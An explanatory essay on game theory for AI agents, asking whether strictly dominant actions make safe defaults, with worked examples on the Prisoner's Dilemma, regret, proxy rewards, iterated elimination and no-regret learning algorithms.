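# Whether dominant actions are safe defaults for learning agents in shared environments

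## What is a dominant action, and what would make it a safe default?

In game theory, a *strictly dominant action* gives an agent a higher payoff than any alternative would, whatever the other agents do. An agent with such an action can choose well without predicting anyone else. This makes the action appealing as a default to people who build AI systems, because a bidding program, or an assistant that negotiates for its user, will often meet agents its designers know nothing about. Whether the default is safe depends partly on how the agent knows its payoffs, partly on whether the other agents can react, and largely on what "safe" means.

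Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several parties at once. Game theorists have mostly had people in mind. In *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Vidal points out that the field's standard solutions assume smart, well-informed players and do not necessarily explain what machine-learning agents do. Researchers still apply game theory's vocabulary to software. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the textbook definition of a game to agents built on large language models. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) match terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, to those of game theory, where a "reward" is called a payoff and a "policy" is called a strategy.

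### Two agents on one network link

*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) introduces games with an example of two users sharing a network, which works equally well if software agents replace the users. Both agents send data using TCP, a protocol that controls internet traffic. A correct implementation of TCP slows down when the link is congested, while a defective one keeps sending at full speed. If both agents run the correct version, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective version, each has an average delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one runs the defective version, it has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

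This is a complete *game*, with agents, a set of actions for each agent (correct or defective), and a *payoff* for each agent in every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, by that agent's own objective. Here it is the negative of the delay, so less delay means a higher payoff. Each agent chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the same two agents play repeatedly, each round is a *stage game*.

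An agent may hold a *belief* about the others, which assigns a probability to each thing they might do. Its *best response* is the action with the highest average payoff given that belief. A strategy is either a single action or a rule for choosing among actions at random, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. On the network link, two defective implementations form a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switched back to the correct version alone would increase its delay from 3 milliseconds to 4.

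### The definition

Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for the payoff to an agent that takes action *a* while all the others take the combination of actions *b*. Action *a* is **strictly dominant** if

*u*(*a*, *b*) > *u*(*a*′, *b*) for every other available action *a*′ and every *b*.

A strictly dominant action *a* gives a higher payoff than every alternative against every combination *b* of the others' actions. Action *a* is **weakly dominant** if *u*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*a*′, *b*) for every *a*′ and every *b*, and if, for each *a*′, the inequality is strict for at least one *b*. A weakly dominant action is never worse than an alternative and sometimes better, but it can tie.

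Because *b* is the same on both sides of the inequality, the actions are compared case by case, with the others' behavior held fixed. Dominance therefore does not require the worst result of one action to beat the best result of another. On the network link, the defective version can leave its user with a delay of 3 milliseconds, while the correct version can deliver a delay of 1. The defective version is still strictly dominant, because it gives a delay of 0 rather than 1 when the other agent is well behaved, and 3 rather than 4 when it is not.

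An action is *dominated* if at least one other available action beats it whatever the other agents do. A dominant action must beat all the others in this way. When an agent has only two actions, a strictly dominant action always comes with a dominated one. Vidal gives a small game in which an agent receives 8 or 9 from action A, depending on the opponent, and 1 or 3 from action B, so A is dominant and B is dominated. With three or more actions, an agent can have a dominated action and no dominant one.

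Dominated actions can also be hard to spot. For example, an agent might have three actions and its opponent two. The agent's first action yields a reward of 3 or 0, depending on the opponent's choice, its second yields 1 either way, and its third yields 0 or 4. The second action is dominated because a coin flip between the other two averages 1.5 or 2, even though neither of them alone beats it in both cases. As Vidal observes, an agent has infinitely many such mixtures to check, so it is sometimes hard to justify assuming that it will find the better option.

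### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game with a dominant action is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, tried out a game of this kind on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Whatever the accomplice does, a suspect is better off confessing, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. Staying silent is "cooperating" (with the accomplice) and confessing is "defecting." With the conventional numbers, the payoffs are these, the row agent's first:

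| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is strictly dominant for the row agent because it has the higher payoff in both columns. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The game is symmetric, so defecting is also strictly dominant for the column agent, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

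The argument holds for any payoffs that rank exploiting a cooperator first, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and being exploited last. The network link is therefore also a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 0, −1, −3 and −4 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the exploited side received 1 instead of 0, defecting would still yield 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, but both actions would yield 1 against a defector, so defecting would be only weakly dominant.

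### Games with no dominant action

In another of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's examples, two drivers approach each other in a country with no traffic rules, and each picks a side of the road.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left is better if the other driver keeps left (the first column), and right is better if the other driver keeps right (the second), so neither action is dominant or dominated. The agent's best action depends entirely on what it believes the other driver will do. If it believes the other driver will keep left with probability *p*, the expected payoff is *p* for left and 1 − *p* for right, so left is the best response when *p* is above one half and right is the best response when *p* is below it. Both-left and both-right are Nash equilibria, and the payoffs don't favor either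 one. Two software agents that have to agree on a common data format face the same problem.

The Prisoner's Dilemma itself can lose its dominant action when the list of actions grows. The encyclopedia describes a version with a third move, "neither." With the numbers above, the row agent's payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other chooses "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 5 |
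| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Agent chooses "neither"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Neither" is dominated, since defecting gives a higher payoff in every column. Defecting is no longer dominant, however, because cooperating gives a higher payoff in the last column. The agent can safely rule out "Neither", but to choose between cooperating and defecting it needs some view of what the other agent will do.

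### What a default is

A *default* is what a deployed agent does when it knows nothing about the other agents. It has no record of their past behavior, no information about their goals or training, and not even rough probabilities. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use the term "pre-Bayesian" for models like this, in which an agent has no beliefs about the others. Advice to play a best response doesn't help such an agent, because it has no beliefs to respond to.

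An agent can identify a dominant action without knowing how the other players reason. Standard game theory assumes that each player is rational, knows that the others are rational, knows that they know it, and so on. The argument for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. That requirement is much easier to meet for an agent among strangers.

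An agent needs to know its own reward function to recognize a dominant action, and learning agents often lack this knowledge. Albrecht and colleagues explain that agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning typically know neither their own reward functions nor those of other agents, and experience only the rewards that follow from their actions. Such an agent may well have a dominant action without being able to recognize it.

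Dominant actions are also rare in naturally occurring games, according to Shoham and Leyton-Brown, and are common mainly in games that experts design, such as certain auctions. A small change to a game can remove them. Suppose that each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma may decline to interact, and that both receive 2 if either does. Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, with a payoff of 5, but the best reply to a defector is now to decline, which yields 2 instead of 1. Many software agents can decline in this way. When no action is dominant, a default needs another basis, such as the best payoff that the agent can guarantee itself.

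### Three meanings of "safe"

Calling an action safe can mean three different things, and the case for dominance directly supports only the first. An action is *safe from regret* if the agent could not have done better with another action, whatever the other agents do. It is *safe for the principal* if the person or organization the agent acts for gets an acceptable result. It is *safe for others* if it does not harm the group of agents as a whole or anyone outside the game.

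An agent's regret in a single round is the most it could have earned given what the others did, minus what it actually earned. The table below shows the row agent's regret, its payoff, and the pair's combined payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Agent | Other | Agent's regret | Agent's payoff | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 1 | 2 |
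| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Defecting has no regret in either case, because a strictly dominant action is the best reply to anything the others might do in that round. This holds whether the opponent is hostile or acts at random. On the road without traffic rules, by contrast, each side has a regret of 1 in one of the two columns.

A dominant action can still be unsafe for the principal. Suppose the principal needs a payoff of at least 2 to cover its costs. Against another defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0, so the agent is right to defect, but the principal still falls short. Dominance depends only on how the payoffs of the agent's options compare, not on whether any of them is high enough. Subtracting 10 from every payoff in the matrix leaves defection strictly dominant, with zero regret, but mutual defection then yields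 −9.

A dominant action may also fail to be a safe default if the payoffs leave out something the principal cares about. If an agent on the network link counts only milliseconds, it will run the defective version with no regret, even if its owner would rather stay on good terms with the network's operator.

Better control over each agent would close that gap but would not guarantee a good outcome. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a study of principals who each hand their decisions to an agent, shows that the principals' loss of welfare can be arbitrarily large in a game's only Nash equilibrium, even when every principal controls its own agent perfectly. For example, if the payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 3 to 1,000 and the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 to 1,002, defecting is still strictly dominant. Both agents still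 end up with 1, which is 999 less than each principal would have received from mutual cooperation.

Having no regret also doesn't make an agent's action safe for others. When both agents take their dominant action, the pair's total is 2, the lowest in the table. The highest total, 6, occurs in the only outcome where both agents have a regret of 2.

The matrix leaves out third parties, so it cannot show whether they are harmed. Their interests may conflict with the players' interests. In Tucker's story, the prosecutor is pleased when both suspects confess. Conversely, sellers who cooperate to keep prices high do so at their customers' expense, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes algorithmic collusion in the German retail gasoline market among its case studies. Developers are unlikely to find such harms by testing an agent on its own. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis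 of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion among the dynamics that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict.

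## Why does a dominant action need no model of the other agents?

An agent with a strictly dominant action can ignore its beliefs about the others because averaging cannot reverse an inequality that holds in every case. Suppose the agent believes that the others will take the combination of actions *b* with probability *p*(*b*). To find the expected payoff of an action, it multiplies the payoff in each case by the probability of that case and adds up the results. The expected advantage of action *a* over another action *a*′ is therefore

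Σ *p*(*b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)], summed over every *b*.

If *a* is strictly dominant, every difference in brackets is positive. Probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is positive too. This holds for any *p*, so the agent makes the same choice whether it expects cooperation or hostility, or has no idea what to expect.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the other agent cooperates and 1 more if it defects. If the other agent cooperates with probability *p*, the expected advantage of defecting is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. This is between 1 and 2 for every *p*, so evidence about the other agent can change the size of the advantage but not which action earns more.

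Conversely, an action that is strictly best under every belief must be strictly best against every *b*, because being certain that the others will do *b* is itself a belief. Strictly dominant actions are therefore the only ones an agent can know to be strictly best without a model of the others. A weakly dominant action is also a best response to any belief, but it may tie with an alternative if the agent rules out the cases in which the weakly dominant action does better.

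This reasoning treats other agents' actions like any other source of uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who puts the acts of other agents in the same category as chance events and natural disasters. All of these are facts about an uncertain world that an agent may have beliefs about.

Those beliefs still help to predict the outcome, and so to decide whether to take part, even though they cannot affect what the agent does once it is playing. A defector's expected payoff is 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which ranges from 1 to 5. A principal that needs an average of at least 2 should therefore want to know whether *p* is at least one quarter before it sends an agent into the game.

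### What the proof assumes

The proof works only if the agent knows its own payoff in every case. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call this a subtle matter because a player's payoff may depend on circumstances that only others know. They suggest treating the payoff as the player's expected payoff, which the player always knows. But calculating that expectation can require a model of the other agents.

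In a used-car market, a buyer cannot put a single value on an offer without predicting which owners will accept it. In the version used in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022), cars are equally likely to be of high, medium or low quality, and only their owners know which. The three types are worth $1,000, $500 and $0 to a buyer, and $800, $400 and $0 to their owners. If the buyer offers $450 and every owner accepts, the average car on sale is worth $500 to the buyer, who expects to gain $50. If the owners of the best cars refuse, the average falls to $250 and the buyer expects to lose $200.

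The proof also uses the same *p*(*b*) for both actions, which is correct only if the others' actions do not depend on the agent's own. If an opponent always matched the agent's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating would yield 3 and defecting 1, even though defecting is better against each fixed move. Two copies of the same model might be in a similar position. This independence assumption is standard in single-agent decision theory. As Aumann and Brandenburger note, the decision maker in Leonard Savage's classic account can react to the state of the world but cannot affect it.

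Finally, the payoffs must capture what the principal wants, and the round must have no later consequences that matter. If the agents will meet again, an opponent may later punish a defection, and the payoffs of a single round don't include that punishment.

### When the payoffs are wrong

Designers often reward an agent for a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what the principal wants. A proxy can make the wrong action dominant. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company and its reward is the discount it gets. It can press hard or bargain moderately, and the seller may be flexible or firm. Pressing hard gets a larger discount, but the seller then ships late, which costs the company 3.

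| | Discount, flexible seller | Discount, firm seller | Value to company, flexible seller | Value to company, firm seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Press hard** | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Bargain moderately** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If a buying agent's reward counts only the discount, pressing hard is strictly dominant, so the agent will press hard with every seller. This is the worse action in every case, because bargaining moderately is strictly dominant when late delivery is counted too.

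The harm the proxy does depends on the size of the cost it omits. If a late delivery costs *c*, the true advantage of pressing hard is 2 − *c* against a flexible seller and 1 − *c* against a firm one. When *c* is below 1, the agent still picks the right action. When *c* is between 1 and 2, the company has no dominant action, although its agent appears to have one. When *c* is above 2, pressing hard is worse for the company against both sellers, but the agent still does it. Learning more about sellers would not correct the mistake, because the agent's choice does not depend on what sellers do.

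Even with the right objective, the agent may have only estimates of its payoffs. Suppose each estimate is within *e* of the true value. The estimate for action *a* could be *e* too high while the estimate for *a*′ is *e* too low, so the true gap between them could be up to 2*e* smaller than the estimated gap. The agent can be sure that *a* is strictly dominant only if every estimated gap is greater than 2*e*.

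With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as estimates, defecting beats cooperating by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector. If each estimate is within *e* = 0.4 of the true payoff, both gaps exceed 2*e* = 0.8, so defecting is certain to be dominant. If *e* is 0.6, the gap of 1 is smaller than 2*e* = 1.2, and the true payoffs against a defector could be 0.4 for defecting and 0.6 for cooperating.

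The number of gaps to check grows quickly with the number of other agents. Ten other agents with two actions each can produce 1,024 combinations of actions. An agent with three actions has to compare its candidate with two alternatives in each combination, which makes 2,048 comparisons. Many of these combinations may never have occurred in the agent's data.

When an agent cannot certify that an action is dominant, a model of the other agents becomes useful again. The agent then needs only the average gap, weighted by its belief, to exceed 2*e*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *e* at 0.6, the average estimated gap is 1 + *p*, where *p* is the probability that the other agent cooperates, so it exceeds 1.2 when *p* is above 0.2. An agent with good evidence that *p* is that high can be sure that defecting has the higher expected payoff, even though it cannot be sure that defecting is dominant.

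### Iterated elimination

An agent without a dominant action may still be able to narrow its options by *iterated elimination*. It removes every player's dominated actions, then removes any that have become dominated in the smaller game, and repeats until none remain. The agent needs only its own payoffs to remove its own dominated actions in the first round. To go further, it must know the others' payoffs and trust the others to avoid dominated actions.

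A guessing game shows how these assumptions accumulate. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and loses a dollar for every point between its guess and the target, which is two thirds of the average guess. The average cannot be above 100, so the target cannot be above 66.7, and a guess of 66.7 beats any higher guess whatever the others do. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot be above 44.4, and so on.

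| Round | Highest guess left | What the player must assume about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing |
| 2 | 44.4 | They are rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | They are rational and believe that everyone else is |
| 4 | 19.8 | They also believe that everyone else believes this |

After *k* rounds, the highest guess left is 100 × (2/3)^*k*. It drops below 1 in round 12, and only a guess of 0 survives every round.

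The reasoning is valid, but a player who acts on it can lose badly if the others do not reason as far, a risk that a strictly dominant action does not carry. If the others in a large group guess 50 on average, the target is about 33. A player who guesses 0 loses about $33, while one who stops after the second round and guesses 44.4 loses about $11.

Language models seem to adjust to this risk. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) tested several in such guessing games and found that they took their opponents' sophistication into account. According to HSE University, a model typically chose a number close to 0 against people at game theory conferences and a much higher one against first-year undergraduates.

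The usual contest is simpler to solve with two players. The guess closest to the target wins. If the guesses are *x* and *y*, the target is (*x* + *y*)/3, which is below their midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2, so the lower guess wins unless they are equal. Guessing 0 is therefore weakly dominant, and a player can choose it without considering the opponent. Yet *Strategizing with AI* (2025) found that every model failed to guess 0. The models adapted to their opponents when that was useful but did not recognize that they could ignore them in this game.

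An agent also cannot assume that other AI systems will all reason to the same depth. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* compared 22 language models and found that some reasoned more deeply than others. The models also differed in style, with some reasoning from beliefs about their opponents and others looking for the option with the best worst case.

Iterated elimination can also lead to a bad outcome when everyone reasons well. In the used-car market that Wu and colleagues describe, the buyer first rules out prices above $500, the average value of all the cars. The owners of the best cars then leave, because they want at least $800. The remaining cars are worth $250 on average, so the buyer rules out prices above that, and the owners of medium-quality cars leave too, so that only the worthless cars are left to trade.

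### Rationalizability

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced *rationalizable* actions in 1984. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, where that belief gives weight only to actions that are themselves best responses to some such belief, and so on. In two-player games, the rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive iterated elimination, provided the players also remove actions that a random mixture dominates. With more players, the two sets can differ, depending on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated.

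Iterated elimination thus corresponds to *common belief in rationality*, which means that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* describes this equivalence as well known.

Even such a strong condition may not settle what to do. On the road without traffic rules, neither side is dominated, so both are rationalizable. One driver may keep left while the other keeps right, each expecting the other to choose the same side as itself. They then collide, even though both responded sensibly to what they believed.

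### Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs

The two drivers have wrong beliefs about each other, so their choices do not form a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what players would have to know for their beliefs to be consistent. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium. But an agent that has just met a stranger does not know what the stranger has chosen.

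Their main results assume that players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices, where knowing something means giving it a probability of 1. Suppose that both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes they will do. Any action that the first player thinks the second might take must then be a best response to the second player's belief, since the first player knows that belief and knows that the second is rational. The same holds in the other direction, so each player's belief gives weight only to best responses, and the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

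With three or more players, two of them may disagree about a third, so Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The players must have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information does. Their beliefs about one another must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on forever. Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that no finite number of these levels is enough.

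These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example of how one party might know another's beliefs, a car buyer knows the statistics on customers' bargaining that a salesman relies on, and so knows what he expects of her. An agent that meets unfamiliar software rarely has such information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't need any, because its own payoffs are enough to identify the dominant action.

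### Strategic relevance

An agent without a dominant action may still not need to model every other agent. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised a way to find out which other decisions it can ignore. They presented it first in a 2001 conference paper and then in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003). They draw a game as a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows to show what affects what. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it makes that decision. A *decision rule* states what the agent will do for each thing it might see.

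One decision is *strategically relevant* to another if changing the rule for the first can make a previously optimal rule for the second no longer optimal. To test for this, Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, add a variable to the diagram that represents the other agent's choice of rule, with an arrow into that agent's decision. They then hold fixed the first agent's decision and everything it sees when making it, and check whether the new variable could still influence any of the first agent's payoffs that its decision affects. If not, the first agent can optimize its decision without knowing the other's rule.

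In their example, Alice wants a view of the ocean and considers poisoning a tree that belongs to her neighbor, Bob. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick and can call a tree doctor. Alice needs to predict what Bob will do, because a doctor might save the tree. Bob has no dominant action, since calling the doctor may be worthwhile only if the tree is sick. But he can choose well without a model of Alice, because poison can kill the tree only by making it sick, and he can see whether it is sick.

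However, seeing what another agent did is not always enough to choose the best action. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) describes an AI system that hires workers. It can see whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working. In the version with payoffs in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), the company gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. Suppose that a quarter of applicants are hard-working. If only hard workers go to university, the system should hire a graduate, for a payoff of 3 instead of −1. If everyone goes, hiring a graduate yields −0.75 on average and rejecting one yields −0.25, so the system should reject the graduate. The system therefore needs to know how workers decide whether to go to university.

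The workers' best choice and the hiring rule depend on each other. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same analysis to learning agents and warns that this circular dependence can leave their decision rules mismatched.

In larger games, the test can show how little an agent has to model. Koller and Milch imagine landowners along a new road who decide in turn what to build, each able to see what stands just to the north. Each decision relies directly on only two others, those for the plots across the road and immediately to the south. Their algorithm used this structure to find an equilibrium for 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes, although the full game tree would have 3^68 endpoints.

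The test cannot detect dominance because it uses only the diagram's arrows, not the sizes of the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both decisions affect both agents' payoffs, so the diagram allows each decision to rely on the other. Given the actual payoffs, neither does, because defecting is best whatever rule the other agent follows. Koller and Milch acknowledge that particular payoffs can remove reliance in this way. But when the test rules out reliance, the result holds for any payoffs that fit the diagram. Bob could badly misjudge what his tree is worth and still be right not to model Alice, whereas an agent that relies on dominance needs payoff estimates accurate enough to pass the 2*e* test.

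## Can a learning agent find its dominant action from experience?

An agent that doesn't know its payoffs has to estimate them by playing. In the hardest common setting, called *bandit feedback*, it learns only the payoff of the action it took, not what the others did or what its other actions would have earned. Wu and colleagues point out that it may not even know other agents exist.

Such an agent can still find a strictly dominant action, but comparing average payoffs can mislead it. Dominance compares two actions against the same behavior by the others, whereas the agent's records of two actions come from different rounds, in which the others may have behaved differently. Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperated in ten rounds when the other agent cooperated, and defected in ten rounds when the other defected. It would average 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting,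 so cooperating would look better even though defecting is dominant. If the agent instead picks its action at random in each round, the other agent's simultaneous choice cannot depend on which action comes up, so the agent can compare the two actions fairly.

### Regret and multiplicative weights

An agent's *regret* over a series of rounds is the total that the best fixed action would have earned against the others' actual actions, minus the agent's own total. If the other agent cooperates, defects and cooperates again, always defecting earns 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. An agent that cooperated in the first round and defected afterwards earned 3 + 1 + 5 = 9, so its regret is 2. The calculation holds the others' past actions fixed, even if they would have reacted to the agent playing differently. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero against any opponents.

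The most obvious learning rule is to play whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. If the agent can see what every action would have earned, this rule finds a strictly dominant action after one round, because that action has the highest total from then on. But the agent doesn't know in advance that it has a dominant action, and without one the rule can fail badly. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that any rule that does not randomize can also fail badly. An opponent that can predict the agent's next action can make that action earn 0 and every other action earn 1. The agent then earns nothing, while the best fixed action earns at least half a point per round on average.

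*Multiplicative weights* is a standard no-regret algorithm that avoids this trap by choosing at random. It takes payoffs between 0 and 1, so the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5 become 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe what each action would have earned in that round.
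4. Multiply each action's weight by (1 + *r*) raised to the power of that payoff, where *r* is the *learning rate*, and return to step 2.

With *r* = 1, an action's weight doubles whenever the action earns 1. The table shows three rounds of the algorithm, starting from an even chance of defecting.

| Round | Other agent | Payoff for defecting | Payoff for cooperating | New weights (defect, cooperate) | Chance of defecting next |
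|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 1 | 0.6 | 2.00, 1.52 | 57% |
| 2 | Defects | 0.2 | 0 | 2.30, 1.52 | 60% |
| 3 | Cooperates | 1 | 0.6 | 4.59, 2.30 | 67% |

The chance of defecting rises in every round because defecting always earns more than cooperating. In practice the learning rate is much lower, so that a run of unusual rounds cannot sway the agent too much.

With bandit feedback, step 3 is impossible, so the agent has to estimate the missing payoffs. In a common method, the agent divides the payoff it received by the probability of choosing that action, and enters 0 for every other action. If it takes an action with probability 0.1 and receives 0.6, it enters 6. It does so in one round out of ten on average, so the average entry is 0.6, which matches the actual payoff. These estimates are noisy, and the agent has to keep trying every action occasionally, so its regret is usually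 higher than with full information.

### How many mistakes can a no-regret learner make?

Low regret guarantees that an agent with a strictly dominant action will almost always play it. Let *D* be the smallest amount by which the dominant action beats any alternative in any case, and let *N* be the number of rounds in which the agent plays something else. In each of those rounds, the dominant action would have earned at least *D* more. In all other rounds, the agent played it anyway. Always playing the dominant action would therefore have earned at least *D* × *N* more than the agent did, so

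*D* × *N* ≤ regret, and therefore *N* ≤ regret / *D*.

In the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting beats cooperating by 0.4 against a cooperator and by 0.2 against a defector, so *D* is 0.2. Hartline gives an upper limit of 2√(*T* ln *K*) on the expected regret of multiplicative weights with a suitable learning rate, where *K* is the number of actions and *T* the number of rounds. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 167. Dividing by *D*, the agent will cooperate in at most about 833 rounds on average, or 8%.

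A tighter standard analysis, which uses a learning rate almost three times as high, lowers the limit on regret to √(*T* ln *K* / 2), or about 59. The agent then cooperates in at most about 295 rounds, or 3%. Against an opponent that always defects, the expected number of rounds in which it cooperates is only about 147. Because the limit on regret grows with the square root of *T*, the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates keeps falling, to at most about 0.3% after a million rounds.

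The guarantee is weak when the gap is small compared with the range of payoffs. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 1,000 and exploiting a cooperator yields 1,002, the smallest gap is still 1, but after rescaling it is only about 0.001. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit on mistakes is then about 59,000, which is useless because it exceeds the number of rounds. The limit falls below the number of rounds only after about 348,000 rounds. If an action is only weakly dominant, as truthful bidding is in some auctions, *D* is zero and the argument gives no limit.

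### Dominated actions without a dominant one

The argument also fails in games that have dominated actions but no dominant one. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives a small example. The row agent's payoffs are below, and the column agent always receives 0.

| | Other plays *a* | Other plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 2 |
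| **Agent plays C** | −1 | 1 |

B beats C by 1 in both columns, so C is dominated. Neither A nor B is dominant, because A is best against *a* and B is best against *b*. Suppose the agents play A and *a* in half of the rounds, B and *b* in a quarter, and C and *b* in the remaining quarter. The row agent earns 1.25 per round. Always playing A would have earned 0.5, always playing B 1, and always playing C 0. The row agent therefore has no regret, although it plays a dominated action in a quarter of the rounds.

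Always playing B would have raised the agent's average by 0.25 in the rounds where it played C, but lowered it by 0.5 in the rounds where it played A. A strictly dominant action would have done at least as well in every round as the action the agent played.

Gibson's example is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. In this kind of equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a distribution and privately tells each agent which action to play. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one fixed action. It is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent can gain by deviating even after hearing its own recommendation. Gibson's example fails this stricter test because an agent told to play C would do better with B.

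These concepts also apply to learning agents without a mediator. The shares of rounds in which the agents played each combination of actions form a distribution. If all the agents are no-regret learners, that distribution approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because having no regret means that no fixed action would have done better.

A learner will avoid dominated actions if it meets a stronger standard, low *swap regret*. Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained by choosing a substitute for each action and playing it every time it had played the original. In Gibson's example, replacing C with B would have raised the row agent's average from 1.25 to 1.5. In general, if one action beats another by at least *D* in every case, an agent that plays the worse one *N* times has a swap regret of at least *D* × *N*. The agent can therefore play the worse action at most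 its swap regret divided by *D* times, whether or not the game has a dominant action. When every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Hartline explains that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to convert any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

### No-regret learners that play only dominated actions

With ordinary regret, the problem can be much worse than in Gibson's game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, describe play that is free of regret and consists entirely of dominated actions. Their example resembles the road without traffic rules. Suppose that each driver can also honk, which lowers that driver's payoff by 0.2 and has no other effect. Keeping left in silence then dominates honking on the left, and the same holds on the right. If both drivers honk in every round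 and alternate sides together, they never collide, and each earns 0.8 per round. A driver who instead always kept to one side in silence would average 0.5, earning 1 in half of the rounds and 0 in the other half. Neither driver therefore has any regret, although both play a dominated action in every round.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example shows that a no-regret condition permits such play, but it does not include a learner that plays this way. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues construct such a learner in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026). Two agents each choose between two identical routes, and the cost of a route equals the number of agents on it. Each agent can also pay a fee of 0.2 that buys nothing, so paying is strictly dominated on either route.

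The agents follow a two-round schedule in which the first takes route 1 and the second takes route 2, and then they swap. Both pay the fee every time, so each has a cost of 1.2 per round. An agent that always took route 1 without paying would have the route to itself only half the time, for an average cost of 1.5.

Each agent stores its own part of the schedule and the costs it should observe if the other agent is following the schedule too. It doesn't need to know the other agent's payoffs. After every round it checks the actual costs against the stored ones, and if they ever differ, it permanently switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm. Its regret stays low while the costs match, and the ordinary algorithm keeps it low afterwards, so the agent is a no-regret learner whatever its opponent does. When two such agents meet, the costs always match, so both pay the pointless fee forever.

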